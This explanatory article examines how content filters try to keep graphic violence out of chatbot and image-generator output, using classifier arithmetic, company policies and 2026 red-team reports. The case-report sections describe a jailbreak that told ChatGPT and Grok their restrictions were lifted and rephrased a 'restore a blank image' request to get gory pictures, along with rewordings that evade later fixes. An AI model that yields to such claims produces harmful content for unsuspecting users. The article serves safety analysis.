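# Can content filters reliably stop AI models from producing graphic violence?

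## How filters try to keep graphic violence out of AI output

A content filter is a program, separate from the AI model that generates text or pictures, that judges a request or a finished output and can block it. Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the image and video generators attached to them, use these filters against many kinds of material, including graphic violence. Graphic violence is text, images or video showing severe injury, mutilation or death in detail, and its bloodiest forms are usually called gore. Critics say a filter added to a finished model can never become rigorous. Others reply that a violent picture only reflects what the user asked for. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing where the filters run and what they compute.

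### From a request to a picture

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The software first splits the conversation into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, defines tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software randomly draws one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs. The process uses no stored list of permitted answers. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different outputs. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* gives this as one reason its chatbot may sometimes break the company's own rules.

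Generating a picture takes an extra step compared with generating text. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the image generator is a tool, a program that the chatbot can call. The language model writes a message to the tool, the tool returns a picture, and the software adds it to the conversation. The image generator therefore works from the language model's words, which can be longer and more specific than the user's request. A company that wants to keep gore out can inspect the user's request, the message to the tool, or the picture itself, and in practice it inspects all three.

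### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a history teacher asks for a realistic illustration of a field hospital on the Western Front in 1916. The request is legitimate, and an accurate picture would show some blood. The teacher will get the picture only if several protective layers, together called the safety stack, allow it.

The earliest filters screen the training data, before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the company's image generator, describes automatic checks over this data to reduce harmful or sensitive content. The passage gives sexual material involving a minor as its example and does not mention violence. A company might hesitate to remove all violent images, because a generator trained on no pictures of wounds would be poor at illustrating a field hospital or a first-aid leaflet.

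The next method is refusal training, which teaches the generating model to decline or soften a request. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully match it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, since September 2025 the company has preferred "safe completion" to a flat refusal, meaning that the model supplies the acceptable part of what the user wanted. In the Model Spec's example, a model asked for erotica should write a love story without the explicit scene. The teacher might get stretchers and bandages but no open wounds. Refusal training is not strictly a filter, because it works by shifting the probabilities of the model's tokens so that a refusal becomes a likely output.

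Prompt filters check a request before anything is generated, and the ChatGPT Images 2.5 stack has two. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI lists this step under "upstream refusals", but it works as a prompt filter. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and any uploaded images before they reach the generator. OpenAI trained it to reason about what a prompt is for as well as what the policies allow. The stack also checks uploaded images together with the instructions, which makes sense because a harmless photograph and a short instruction can combine to produce a violent edit.

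Then the generator makes the picture, and the same safety reasoning model examines it before the teacher sees it. This output filter is the only automatic layer that checks the picture itself, so only it can stop a bloody picture that came from a mild request.

Video needs more checks. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora 2, in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on video frames, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second holds 240 pictures, any of which could be graphic. Sound is also hard to check. The Model Spec bars violent "visceral noises" as well as gory pictures, but a transcript records mainly words and may miss a scream or a breaking bone.

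Text is hard to filter in time because chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI warns in its guide for developers that when they stream answers this way, the safety scores arrive only once the full text is complete. Developers who don't hold the text back will therefore have shown users any graphic violence before the scores arrive.

The last layer acts on users and their accounts. For Sora 2, OpenAI used user reports, automation and human review to find patterns of misuse, then removed content or penalised the user, who could respond. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions suspending accounts only for biological misuse, though it describes broader monitoring. Account review can't stop a user's first violent picture, but it may stop later ones.

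### How a score becomes a block

Most of these layers depend on a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only classifier simple enough to follow from end to end. The team built it for the Singapore government, which uses it to filter both the prompts chatbots receive and the output they produce.

The text first goes to an embedding model, which turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network then turns the list into scores between 0 and 1. One score is for unsafe content in general. The others cover six categories of harm, each at two levels of severity, and for each category the final step is

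(p₁, p₂) = σ(Dense(h))

Here h is the network's internal summary of the text, Dense is a weighted sum of the numbers in that summary, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1. The score p₁ estimates the probability that the text reaches at least the lower level of severity, and p₂ estimates the probability that it reaches the upper level. The design keeps p₂ from exceeding p₁, because any text that reaches the upper level has also reached the lower one.

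The network was trained on 26,207 texts labelled by three language models, which Tan and colleagues chose because their judgements were closest to those of six human annotators. A classifier trained this way imperfectly predicts the labels a particular panel would give, and has no independent measure of harm. On about 4% of examples, its general score conflicted with its category scores.

An image classifier does the same job on pixels. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that takes both text and images. It returns one score for "violence", which covers depictions of death, violence or physical injury, and another for "violence/graphic", which covers the same things in graphic detail. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scored above 0.8 for violence.

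A filter blocks an item when its score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Tan and colleagues used 0.5 in their tests, but that number is arbitrary. In a forum thread titled *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer complained that OpenAI's model had flagged an image for violence at a score of only 0.35, and worried about harmless pictures that happen to contain a weapon or a skull. The worry is reasonable. OpenAI calibrates its scores to reflect the likelihood that an item belongs in the category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. If the calibration holds, about 65 of every 100 images that score 0.35 are not violent. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

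Three terms describe how well a filter does at a given threshold:

- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the filter catches.
- The miss rate is the share of truly violating items that it lets through, so it equals one minus recall.
- A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of all acceptable items that meet this fate.

If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate its rules on violence, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% will catch 950 of the violating requests and miss 50. It will also block 1% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, which is 9,990. More than nine in ten of its 10,940 blocks will therefore be mistakes.

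The lopsided result comes from the low base rate, not a fault in the filter: only one in a thousand requests was violating. If 100,000 of a million requests were violating, the same filter would catch 95,000, miss 5,000 and wrongly block 9,000, so more than nine in ten blocks would be correct. A test made up largely of violent prompts can therefore measure recall well but show very little about how often ordinary users are wrongly blocked.

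Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below is the example just given. The recall and false positive figures in the other two rows are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, so the filter blocks more | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
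| Starting point | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Higher, so the filter blocks less | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 |

Going from the middle row to the top one catches 40 more violating requests but wrongly blocks 39,960 more acceptable ones, or 999 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is using the service. For Sora 2, OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users it believed to be under 18.

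How much a second filter helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the company adds an output filter with the same error rates as the prompt filter. If the two make their mistakes independently, the output filter catches 95% of the 50 requests that got past the prompt filter, leaving two or three, but wrongful blocks nearly double, to about 19,880. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because filters that a company trains on similar data under the same policy will often miss the same requests. In the worst case, all 50 still get through.

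### Where companies draw the line

These calculations assume that someone knows which 1,000 requests truly broke the rules. That is fairly simple to determine for some material, such as sexual images of children, which companies ban in every setting. Violence is harder to judge because depictions of it have many legitimate uses. Newspapers print photographs of the war dead, history books describe massacres, surgeons learn from pictures of opened bodies, and horror films arguably need blood. An autopsy photograph is the same whether the person requesting it is a medical student or someone who enjoys looking at corpses. Only the purpose of the request separates the two cases, and users can misstate it.

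OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the company's moderation model classifies each category of text. The scores take into account all possible thresholds for flagging text, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.875 on violence, 0.822 on graphic violence and 0.790 on hate. Small gaps mean little because the scores depend partly on how common each category was in the test data, but violence looks harder to classify than sexual content and no harder than hate.

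The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from producing "extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. In June 2026, a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline quoted the same sentence from what was then the latest version. OpenAI does not mention gore in its list of changes for the August 18, 2026 update, but the list includes some small edits that it does not describe.

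That rule depends heavily on the word "extreme", which the section containing it doesn't define. The section gives worked examples of a steamy story and a question about sex education, but none about gore. The exceptions are also broad, since "artistic" could cover nearly any horror story and "other contexts" leaves the list open. A separate rule lets the model translate or summarise a gory passage that the user has pasted in, as long as it adds no new forbidden content.

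The ban also ranks below OpenAI's firmest rules. It sits at the "system" level, so OpenAI can switch it off but users and outside developers cannot. OpenAI's rule against helping violent extremists sits at the "root" level, which no message can override. The difference matters because OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, after many users had asked for a "grown-up mode". But OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers. Since December 2025, the Model Spec has required the assistant to refuse violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's release notes.

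Google's rule is that Gemini should not produce "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive blood, gore or injuries, or gratuitous violence against animals. OpenAI's wording focuses first on how bloody the content is, while Google's focuses more on whether the blood serves any purpose. A calm, very detailed account of a battlefield amputation might be extreme without being gratuitous, and a throwaway splatter joke might be the reverse. Google also says context matters and names educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, so the two companies leave much the same cases to judgement.

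The classifiers that developers can rent make fewer distinctions than either rule. OpenAI's definition of its "violence" category has no exception for news or medicine. A developer who wants to use it to enforce something like the Model Spec has to supply the exceptions by adjusting the threshold or adding another check. Microsoft's moderation service does more to account for context. It sorts violent content into four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Even this setting causes confusion, because Microsoft's own table labels "low" the least restrictive although it flags the most content.

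Microsoft's definitions also treat text and images very differently. For text, Microsoft places violent or graphic scenes in fiction at the low level, provided they do not glorify the violence or show ill intent. The high level is mostly for terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks. Gore affects the rating of images much more. Wounds and surgical treatment are safe, an unrealistic corpse is low, an autopsy is medium, and graphic injuries, dismemberment and decomposing bodies are high. A novelist's paragraph about a beheading could therefore rate low while a realistic picture of the same scene rates high, and a customer who blocks content rated medium or above would block only the picture. However, *Harm categories*, which sets out Microsoft's finer scale from 0 to 7 for text, lists "medium gore" at level 4 and "high gore" at level 6, so a gory enough paragraph can also rate higher.

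OpenAI and Google make no such distinction in their written rules. The Model Spec applies the same sentence to text, audio and visual content, and Google's rules cover whatever Gemini may "describe or depict". Realism can still affect which filters a company uses. For Sora 2, OpenAI added classifiers against graphic violence for videos that featured real people, though its rule on gore includes no such precaution.

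## Case reports of violent images from ChatGPT and Grok in 2026

In May 2026, staff at Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, sent ChatGPT a request that named no subject. ChatGPT responded with pictures that appear to break OpenAI's rule against extreme gore. Mindgard specialises in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. In July, the company reported that the same request had worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

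### From a joke to gore

Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* traces the request to "restore" a blank image, which started as a joke, to a post on X by a user called Kris Kashtanova. Other users copied the prompt and shared the results, which were strange and often frightening although the prompt asked for nothing violent. When an Android Authority journalist tried it in early June, ChatGPT repeatedly declined, but a different approach produced pictures that the journalist called weird and "sometimes disgusting". Google's Gemini made several pictures that were odd but fairly harmless, and one that "seemed to border on the illegal". Android Authority did not publish that picture or say whether the problem was violence, sex or both.

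Mindgard had looked at the same prompt about a month earlier. Its *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that after researchers changed a word or two, ChatGPT's pictures went from creepy to showing sexual abuse, torture and mutilation. The altered prompt told ChatGPT that its restrictions no longer applied, but did not tell it what to draw. That makes it a jailbreak, an input that gets a model or its safety stack to produce what its rules forbid.

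Accounts differ on how neutral the prompt's wording was. In Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), the journalist Danny Bradbury describes a version that also hinted at graphic material. Mindgard may have tried several wordings, some less neutral than its summary suggests. The BBC, which brought the story to a wide audience, chose not to print the prompt.

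Mindgard likened ChatGPT's pictures to leaked crime-scene photographs. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who described the technique online, wrote that one picture showed a dead woman and that the work left him in tears. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, called the pictures "very gruesome" and said some were also sexualised, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. BBC journalists also reviewed examples, so Mindgard is not the only source for the pictures' existence.

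### OpenAI's response

Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and got an automated reply, according to IBTimes UK. Malwarebytes reported that OpenAI had apparently still not responded to Mindgard's report when Mindgard went public, though it did answer the BBC. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), OpenAI said it had looked into the trend and added safeguards against this type of request. The company also said it combines automatic moderation with human review.

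Humpy Adepu reports in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* that OpenAI also planned to have ChatGPT ask users for whatever was missing from an incomplete request, instead of inventing a picture, as it had been doing.

TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (June 19, 2026) reported that Mindgard's researchers could still get disturbing pictures by making small changes to the prompt, despite the added safeguards. On July 14, Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. It guessed that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" and left the model's underlying tendency to produce such images unchanged.

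That guess is plausible, because a filter built hastily around one wording will often miss a rewording. But Mindgard would have seen much the same thing if OpenAI had made a broader fix that sharply cut the success rate without bringing it to zero. To tell the two apart, Mindgard would need to know how often the original prompt and its variants worked before and after the fix.

### Sorting out the dates

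Secondary accounts disagree about when the story became public. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which cites the BBC, appeared at 1:38 p.m. Pakistan time (9:38 a.m. in London) on June 18, so the BBC story was out by then.

Malwarebytes dates Mindgard's first post to June 22, which is probably too late. Commenters had already linked to and quoted the post in Wudi's forum thread *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, from about June 18. June 22 may be the date of a revision.

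The accounts also disagree about GPT-5.4, the model Mindgard tested. The News International calls it the latest version of ChatGPT, InternetUA calls it the second most recent, and CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* calls it an image generation system. GPT-5.4 is a language model, so its version number does not identify the image generator that made the pictures.

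CybersecAsia makes a more serious mistake when it writes that the prompt worked despite safeguards OpenAI had added after disclosures in January 2026. The January disclosure concerned a different case, in which Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of invented and real people, but not gore. Mindgard found the method on January 1 and later published it as *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Readers who confuse the two cases will think OpenAI had known about the gore prompt for five months when the BBC story appeared, but it had known for seven weeks at most.

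| | Sexualised images of people, ChatGPT | Gory and sexualised images, ChatGPT | Gory and sexualised images, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard finds the problem | January 1 | Early May | June 11 |
| Mindgard tells the company | January 28 | May | June 12 |
| Mindgard publishes | February 19 | By about June 18 | July 14 |

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem in both ChatGPT cases, but Malwarebytes reports that Mindgard got around the first fix by adjusting its prompt.

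### The same prompt on Grok

SpaceXAI also sent Mindgard an automated reply on the day Mindgard reported the problem. A month later, Mindgard published its findings and shared them with Axios, which reported them in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

Mindgard told Axios that Grok would produce nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. One Grok picture that Mindgard describes shows a dead woman covered in blood. Even so, the researchers found Grok's output less disturbing than ChatGPT's. They likened Grok's gore to a horror film and its sexual pictures to a glossy magazine, but said ChatGPT's pictures looked like amateur photographs of real crimes.

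Garraghan suggested that the images differed because the companies had trained their models on different material. The difference could also come from a later stage. Grok's language model may describe scenes to its image generator in a more cinematic way. Or SpaceXAI may use an output filter that catches realistic gore more often than stylised gore, leaving mostly the stylised kind for the researchers to see. A filter based on Microsoft's rating scale for images would have roughly that effect, since the scale puts an unrealistic corpse well below realistic dismemberment. Readers also can't rule out chance without knowing how many pictures Mindgard collected from each product.

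It is less clear that Grok's output broke its owner's rules. SpaceXAI's terms of service warn that Grok may respond with violent content if users "choose certain features or input suggestive or coarse language". By Mindgard's account, its request contained no such language, so the warning doesn't obviously apply. But the warning is much looser than OpenAI's ban on extreme gore, so SpaceXAI may accept some images that OpenAI would count as failures.

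Axios then tried the prompt, and Grok repeatedly refused to make a picture. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it had shared a video of the jailbreak still working over the weekend. Garraghan also predicted that the technique could produce fake pictures of real people and that more testing would probably turn up material serious enough to involve the police, but Mindgard's reported findings on Grok include only the gory and sexual pictures.

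### How much a few pictures can prove

Mindgard obtained several gory images from ChatGPT, and even one would show that its safety stack can fail. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, which suggests that the problem was real.

How often it happens is another question, and Mindgard gave no count of its attempts. The omission matters because the outputs are partly random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

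1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A jailbreak that works half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. One that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A patient tester can get a horrible picture to publish with either jailbreak, and readers of the resulting article can't tell which one was used.

The same arithmetic limits what the refusals Axios received can prove. Axios does not say how many times its journalists tried, but if they tried ten times, a jailbreak that works on a quarter of attempts would still have about a 6% chance of failing every time. Ten refusals would be decent evidence against a jailbreak that nearly always works, but very weak evidence against one that works on a tenth of attempts. In replying that persistence works, Mindgard concedes that the prompt does not work every time,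 which is consistent with the refusals.

The independence assumption is probably wrong. If SpaceXAI had added a filter that recognised the wording, all of Axios's attempts would have failed for the same reason. Mindgard's video makes a complete block less likely, though SpaceXAI could have changed something between the weekend and Axios's test.

Malwarebytes cites a test of Grok in which reporters counted both prompts and failures. The test covered sexualised pictures, so it provides no evidence about gore. Grok produced such pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and five days later for 29 of 43 (67%). These figures show that the failure was routine. With so few prompts, the drop might well be chance, so it isn't good evidence that SpaceXAI improved Grok. Mindgard's pictures come without such counts, so readers can't use them to work out how often the filter failed or whether it improved.

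Mindgard's researchers also chose their wording, altering a prompt that already produced creepy pictures to get worse ones. If they tried fifty alterations and reported the few that worked, a typical alteration might be harmless. This hardly matters for judging how the filters stand up to an attacker, who will search for a working prompt in the same way. It matters much more for judging what ordinary users will see. Thousands of people may have typed the original joke for fun, without expecting a corpse, and the rate at which they got a picture of one is arguably the more worrying number. Android Authority's experience with Gemini suggests that this rate isn't zero for every product, but one journalist's session isn't enough to estimate it.

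Mindgard also has a commercial interest, since it tells readers that organisations need independent red-teaming and sells that service. This gives it a reason to pick the most shocking examples and to use a word like "snuff" in a headline. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the events took place, because the BBC reviewed pictures and Axios saw both the prompt and the video. Mindgard's claims about what the pictures mean deserve more suspicion, such as its statement that ChatGPT "seemed to default to the darkest, most degrading realism it could muster". To establish a default, Mindgard would need to count how often ChatGPT produced such images.

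Some readers who tried the prompt in June reported that they couldn't reproduce the result. They may have used different wording, tried after OpenAI added its safeguards, or not tried often enough. ChatGPT can also behave differently for logged-out visitors than for paying customers. These failures do little to undermine Mindgard's evidence that gore was possible in May, but they suggest that not everyone who types the prompt will be shown gore, despite the impression headlines might give.

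### Which layer failed

Nightingale wrote that ChatGPT's content filters "completely fell away", which describes how the result looked to a user who couldn't see the filters. The pictures reached the screen, so no layer that was running stopped them. Working out which layer should have stopped them takes some inference, because the messages between the components and the filters' scores aren't public.

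The prompts named no subject, so they contained no wounds or weapons for a prompt filter to recognise. They did claim that the restrictions were off, and a commenter in Wudi's thread wondered why OpenAI doesn't block any prompt that makes such a claim. Another replied that there are almost endless ways to reword it. Mindgard's success with small changes supports the second commenter, at least for filters that look for particular phrases. A filter that judges the purpose of a request, as OpenAI's safety reasoning model is supposed to, should do better. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that model examined these prompts or how it classified them.

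The language model may have made the first real mistake by calling the image generator on an incomplete request when it could have asked a question. Either its message to the generator described a violent scene, or the message was vague and the generator added the violence. If the message described a mutilated body, the text checks had an easy target and their failure to stop it would be hard to excuse, but a vague message would have given them almost nothing to catch. OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT ask for the missing material, which could end the whole trend without making any filter better at recognising gore.

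Some commenters blamed the training data, arguing that OpenAI could have left gore out of it. The pictures suggest that the generator had learned from images of injury or something close to them. Nightingale wrote that the dead woman was "based on someone", or on several murdered women. A picture alone can't establish that, because image generators combine elements from many sources, which here could have included stills from horror films, staged photographs and drawings.

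The clearest failure is at the output filter, the only automatic layer that checks the picture itself. It may not have run on these requests, it may have scored the pictures below its threshold, or it may have detected the gore but classed it as artistic, which OpenAI's rule allows.

Fourth, the filter may have performed about as well as OpenAI expected. An output filter with a recall of 95% misses one gory picture in 20. If Mindgard's prompt led the generator to draw 100 gory pictures, the researchers would see about five, enough for a news story. If they saw most of the 100, the filter's recall on this kind of picture was far below 95%, and OpenAI would have a much bigger problem to fix. Mindgard could not have counted the blocked pictures exactly, because a refusal from the language model looks much the same to a user as one from a filter. OpenAI could presumably find the number in its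 logs.

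## Whether violent output merely reflects the prompt

In June 2026, some people discussing Mindgard's pictures online argued that they needed little explanation, because a tester had typed a suggestive request into a model built to complete requests and had got a suggestive picture back. They saw the pictures as evidence about the tester, not about OpenAI's filters.

### The case for blaming the prompt

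These critics compared ChatGPT to a library or a search engine. Libraries stock the Marquis de Sade's books, and search engines find gore for anyone who looks for it. The critics argued that nobody calls that a malfunction, so they saw no reason to call it one when an image generator produces what a user wanted.

Mindgard can answer that its prompt named no subject, but the critics' best point is that a request can steer a generator without naming anything. If someone asks a friend to restore a photograph, hints that its contents are upsetting, and forgets to attach it, the friend will probably imagine something unpleasant. Malwarebytes similarly describes Mindgard's technique as persuading ChatGPT that the original picture was extremely graphic. Other commenters replied that people also apologise for swimsuit photos, ugly dinners and tasteless jokes, so the hint hardly specifies a corpse.

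Grok's owner has put a version of the critics' view into its contract with users. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27 under the company's latest name, warn that Grok's output depends on the user's chosen features, settings and "the prompts you provide". The same warning in an earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service*, covered the user's choice of features and any suggestive or coarse language, but not prompts in general. The new terms define "User Content" as both what the user types and what Grok returns, and make the user responsible for all of it.

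Elon Musk, who runs the company, had made the same argument in January 2026, when Grok was under scrutiny for sexualised pictures. "Obviously, Grok does not spontaneously generate images," he wrote, according to Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it*, adding that it generates them only when users ask.

### Cause, responsibility and failure

The argument conflates three claims: that the prompt caused the picture, that the user is responsible for it, and that the filter did not fail. Someone can accept the first and still reject the other two.

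The prompt had some effect, since Mindgard got worse pictures by changing a word or two. But according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a safety report on an earlier image generator, the language model GPT-4 turned users' vague requests into more detailed prompts, "filling in interesting details". If ChatGPT still works this way, words the user never typed or saw could have led to a gory picture. The same request also produced different kinds of gore on ChatGPT and on Grok, so the prompt can't be the whole cause.

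A user's responsibility for violent output depends on what they knew and intended. A researcher who rewords a prompt until the model depicts mutilation bears much of the responsibility, while someone who copies a joke from social media and gets a picture of a murdered woman bears very little. SpaceXSI's terms treat the two alike. That may matter in a lawsuit, but a contract with users can't establish whether a filter worked.

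Whether the filter failed depends on what the company built it to do. OpenAI told the BBC that its protections are meant to stop pictures that break its policies from reaching users, according to MyJoyOnline. Such a filter has to work even when people ask for forbidden pictures, because those requests are the main reason to have one. A spam filter that delivers spam has failed, even though a spammer sent the message. If a request for gore excused the filter, no filter could ever fail, since every picture follows a request of some kind.

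Musk said that Grok makes images only on request, but he added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might do something unexpected, and he promised to "fix the bug immediately" if it did. He thus conceded that an output can be a bug even when a user's prompt caused it.

The failure in the BBC story is harder to excuse because ChatGPT titled the picture of a dead, bloodied woman "Grim crime scene aftermath". Some part of the product therefore had a fairly accurate plain-English description of the picture. The title may have come from the message to the image generator or from the finished picture, but a text filter could have checked it in either case.

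The critics' one good defence is that the company's rules may allow the picture. A surgeon who asks for an illustration of an amputation and gets one has not exposed a fault. But this defence doesn't depend on who caused the picture. The library comparison also leaves out the filter. A closer comparison is a search engine with safe search turned on, where gore in the results means the setting has failed, whatever the user typed.

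### How a hint changes the odds

The way image generators use a prompt helps explain how a request that never mentions violence could produce it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. The generator starts from random noise, estimates which part of the noise to remove, removes a little, and repeats this around 50 times. The prompt shifts each estimate. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the generator in effect draws a random sample from the pictures that its training has made likely for that prompt.

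Suppose people ask a chatbot to restore 10,000 photographs, of which 100 (1%) are violent. They warn of upsetting content for 60 of the violent photographs and for 198 of the other 9,900. A violent photograph is then 30 times as likely to come with a warning as a nonviolent one (60% against 2%), but about 23% of the photographs with a warning (60 of 258) are violent.

The same sum is shorter with odds, the ratio of violent to non-violent photographs:

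odds after the hint = odds before the hint × 30 = (1/99) × 30 ≈ 0.30

At odds of 0.30 to 1, a generator that had learned these frequencies, and received the warning but no photograph, would draw a violent picture about 23% of the time. Both sides of the online argument are partly right about this example. A harmless picture is still the most likely result, but the warning has raised the chance of a violent one from 1% to about 23%.

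Hints also add up. If the user says that the chatbot's restrictions are off, and such statements are 10 times likelier with violent photographs, the odds rise to about 3 to 1, or 75%. (This assumes the two hints are independent, which is probably too generous to the second one.)

The training data matters just as much in this calculation. If only one photograph in 1,000 were violent, the original hint would raise the chance to about 3%, not 23%. The effects of the prompt and the data multiply, so it makes little sense to ask which one "really" produced the picture.

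Real generators can exaggerate a hint. Schramowski and colleagues give the formula that Stable Diffusion uses at each step:

ε = ε₀ + s(ε₁ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the noise estimate without the prompt, ε₁ is the estimate with it, and s sets how strongly the prompt counts. At s = 1 the generator uses ε₁. Higher values make pictures match their prompts more closely by pushing the estimate past ε₁, away from ε₀, so a hint in the prompt may count for more than it does in the training data.

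Newer models understand more, so they can respond to hints that older models miss. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,184 prompts to seven models that anyone can download, with all external filters off. Two were recent versions of Stable Diffusion, and five combined a language model with an image generator. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, an automatic classifier flagged 20% and 28% of the pictures from the two Stable Diffusion models, and between 30% and 61% from each of the other five.

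Part of the gap arose because some models couldn't follow the prompts. On 50 convoluted prompts, one of the Stable Diffusion models produced garbled pictures 80% of the time, and the classifier passed nearly all garbled pictures as safe. The model garbled almost as many (75.5%) when Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, so its apparent safety did not come from detecting harmful content. When they translated the long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero for unsafe pictures because they couldn't follow the instructions, while three of the other models still produced unsafe pictures 18% to 24% of the time.

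Leng and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures and did not report violence separately, so their rates don't measure how often ordinary users see violent pictures. Their results still suggest that companies should expect vague hints in prompts to have more effect as models improve.

An output filter checks pictures after the generator has drawn them. Suppose 1,000 people send the request with the warning and the generator draws 233 violent pictures. A filter with a recall of 95% will block about 221 of them and let the other 12 through. Without the warning, the generator would have drawn only about 4 violent pictures, because 40 of the 9,742 photographs without a warning are violent. The filter would have missed fewer than one of those on average. The warning explains nearly all of the increase, but the filter still fails to block 12 violent pictures.

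### Toxic text and violent pictures that nobody asked for

Researchers studied output that users hadn't requested in language models before image generators became popular. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut them in half and had language models continue the first halves. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, which estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Toxic text need not be violent, so this is only indirect evidence about gore.

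One of the models was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model without refusal training. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. This happened for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. The 48% figure is much higher than the rate for a single continuation, because 25 draws give a rare event many chances to occur. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure.

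RealToxicityPrompts also tested GPT-2 with no prompt. Of the sets of 25 passages the model wrote, 33% contained at least one toxic passage, which works out to roughly 1.6% of individual passages. Since no user's wording led to these toxic passages, the model must have learned to write them from its training data.

Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further, once on non-toxic web pages and once on toxic ones. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 results is toxic.

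| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2 after more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Both the training data and the prompt affect how toxic the output is. Cleaner training data roughly halved toxic output for non-toxic prompts, but the cleaner model still responded to toxic prompts with toxic text more often than not. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a much larger language model, also found that the output's toxicity closely followed the prompt's. Even with a low-toxicity prompt, at least one of 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic.

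Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, a set they called I2P, and generated ten pictures from each with no safety measures. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Yet automatic classifiers flagged 39% of all the pictures as inappropriate, and 43% of the pictures generated from prompts in the violence category.

A politely worded prompt can still ask for violence, so it would be a mistake to conclude that innocent requests produce violent pictures almost half the time. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reproduces an I2P prompt that asks for a picture, in the style of a nineteenth-century painter, of an assassin striking a victim. The prompt contains no rude language for Perspective API to flag, but whoever wrote it almost certainly expected a violent picture.

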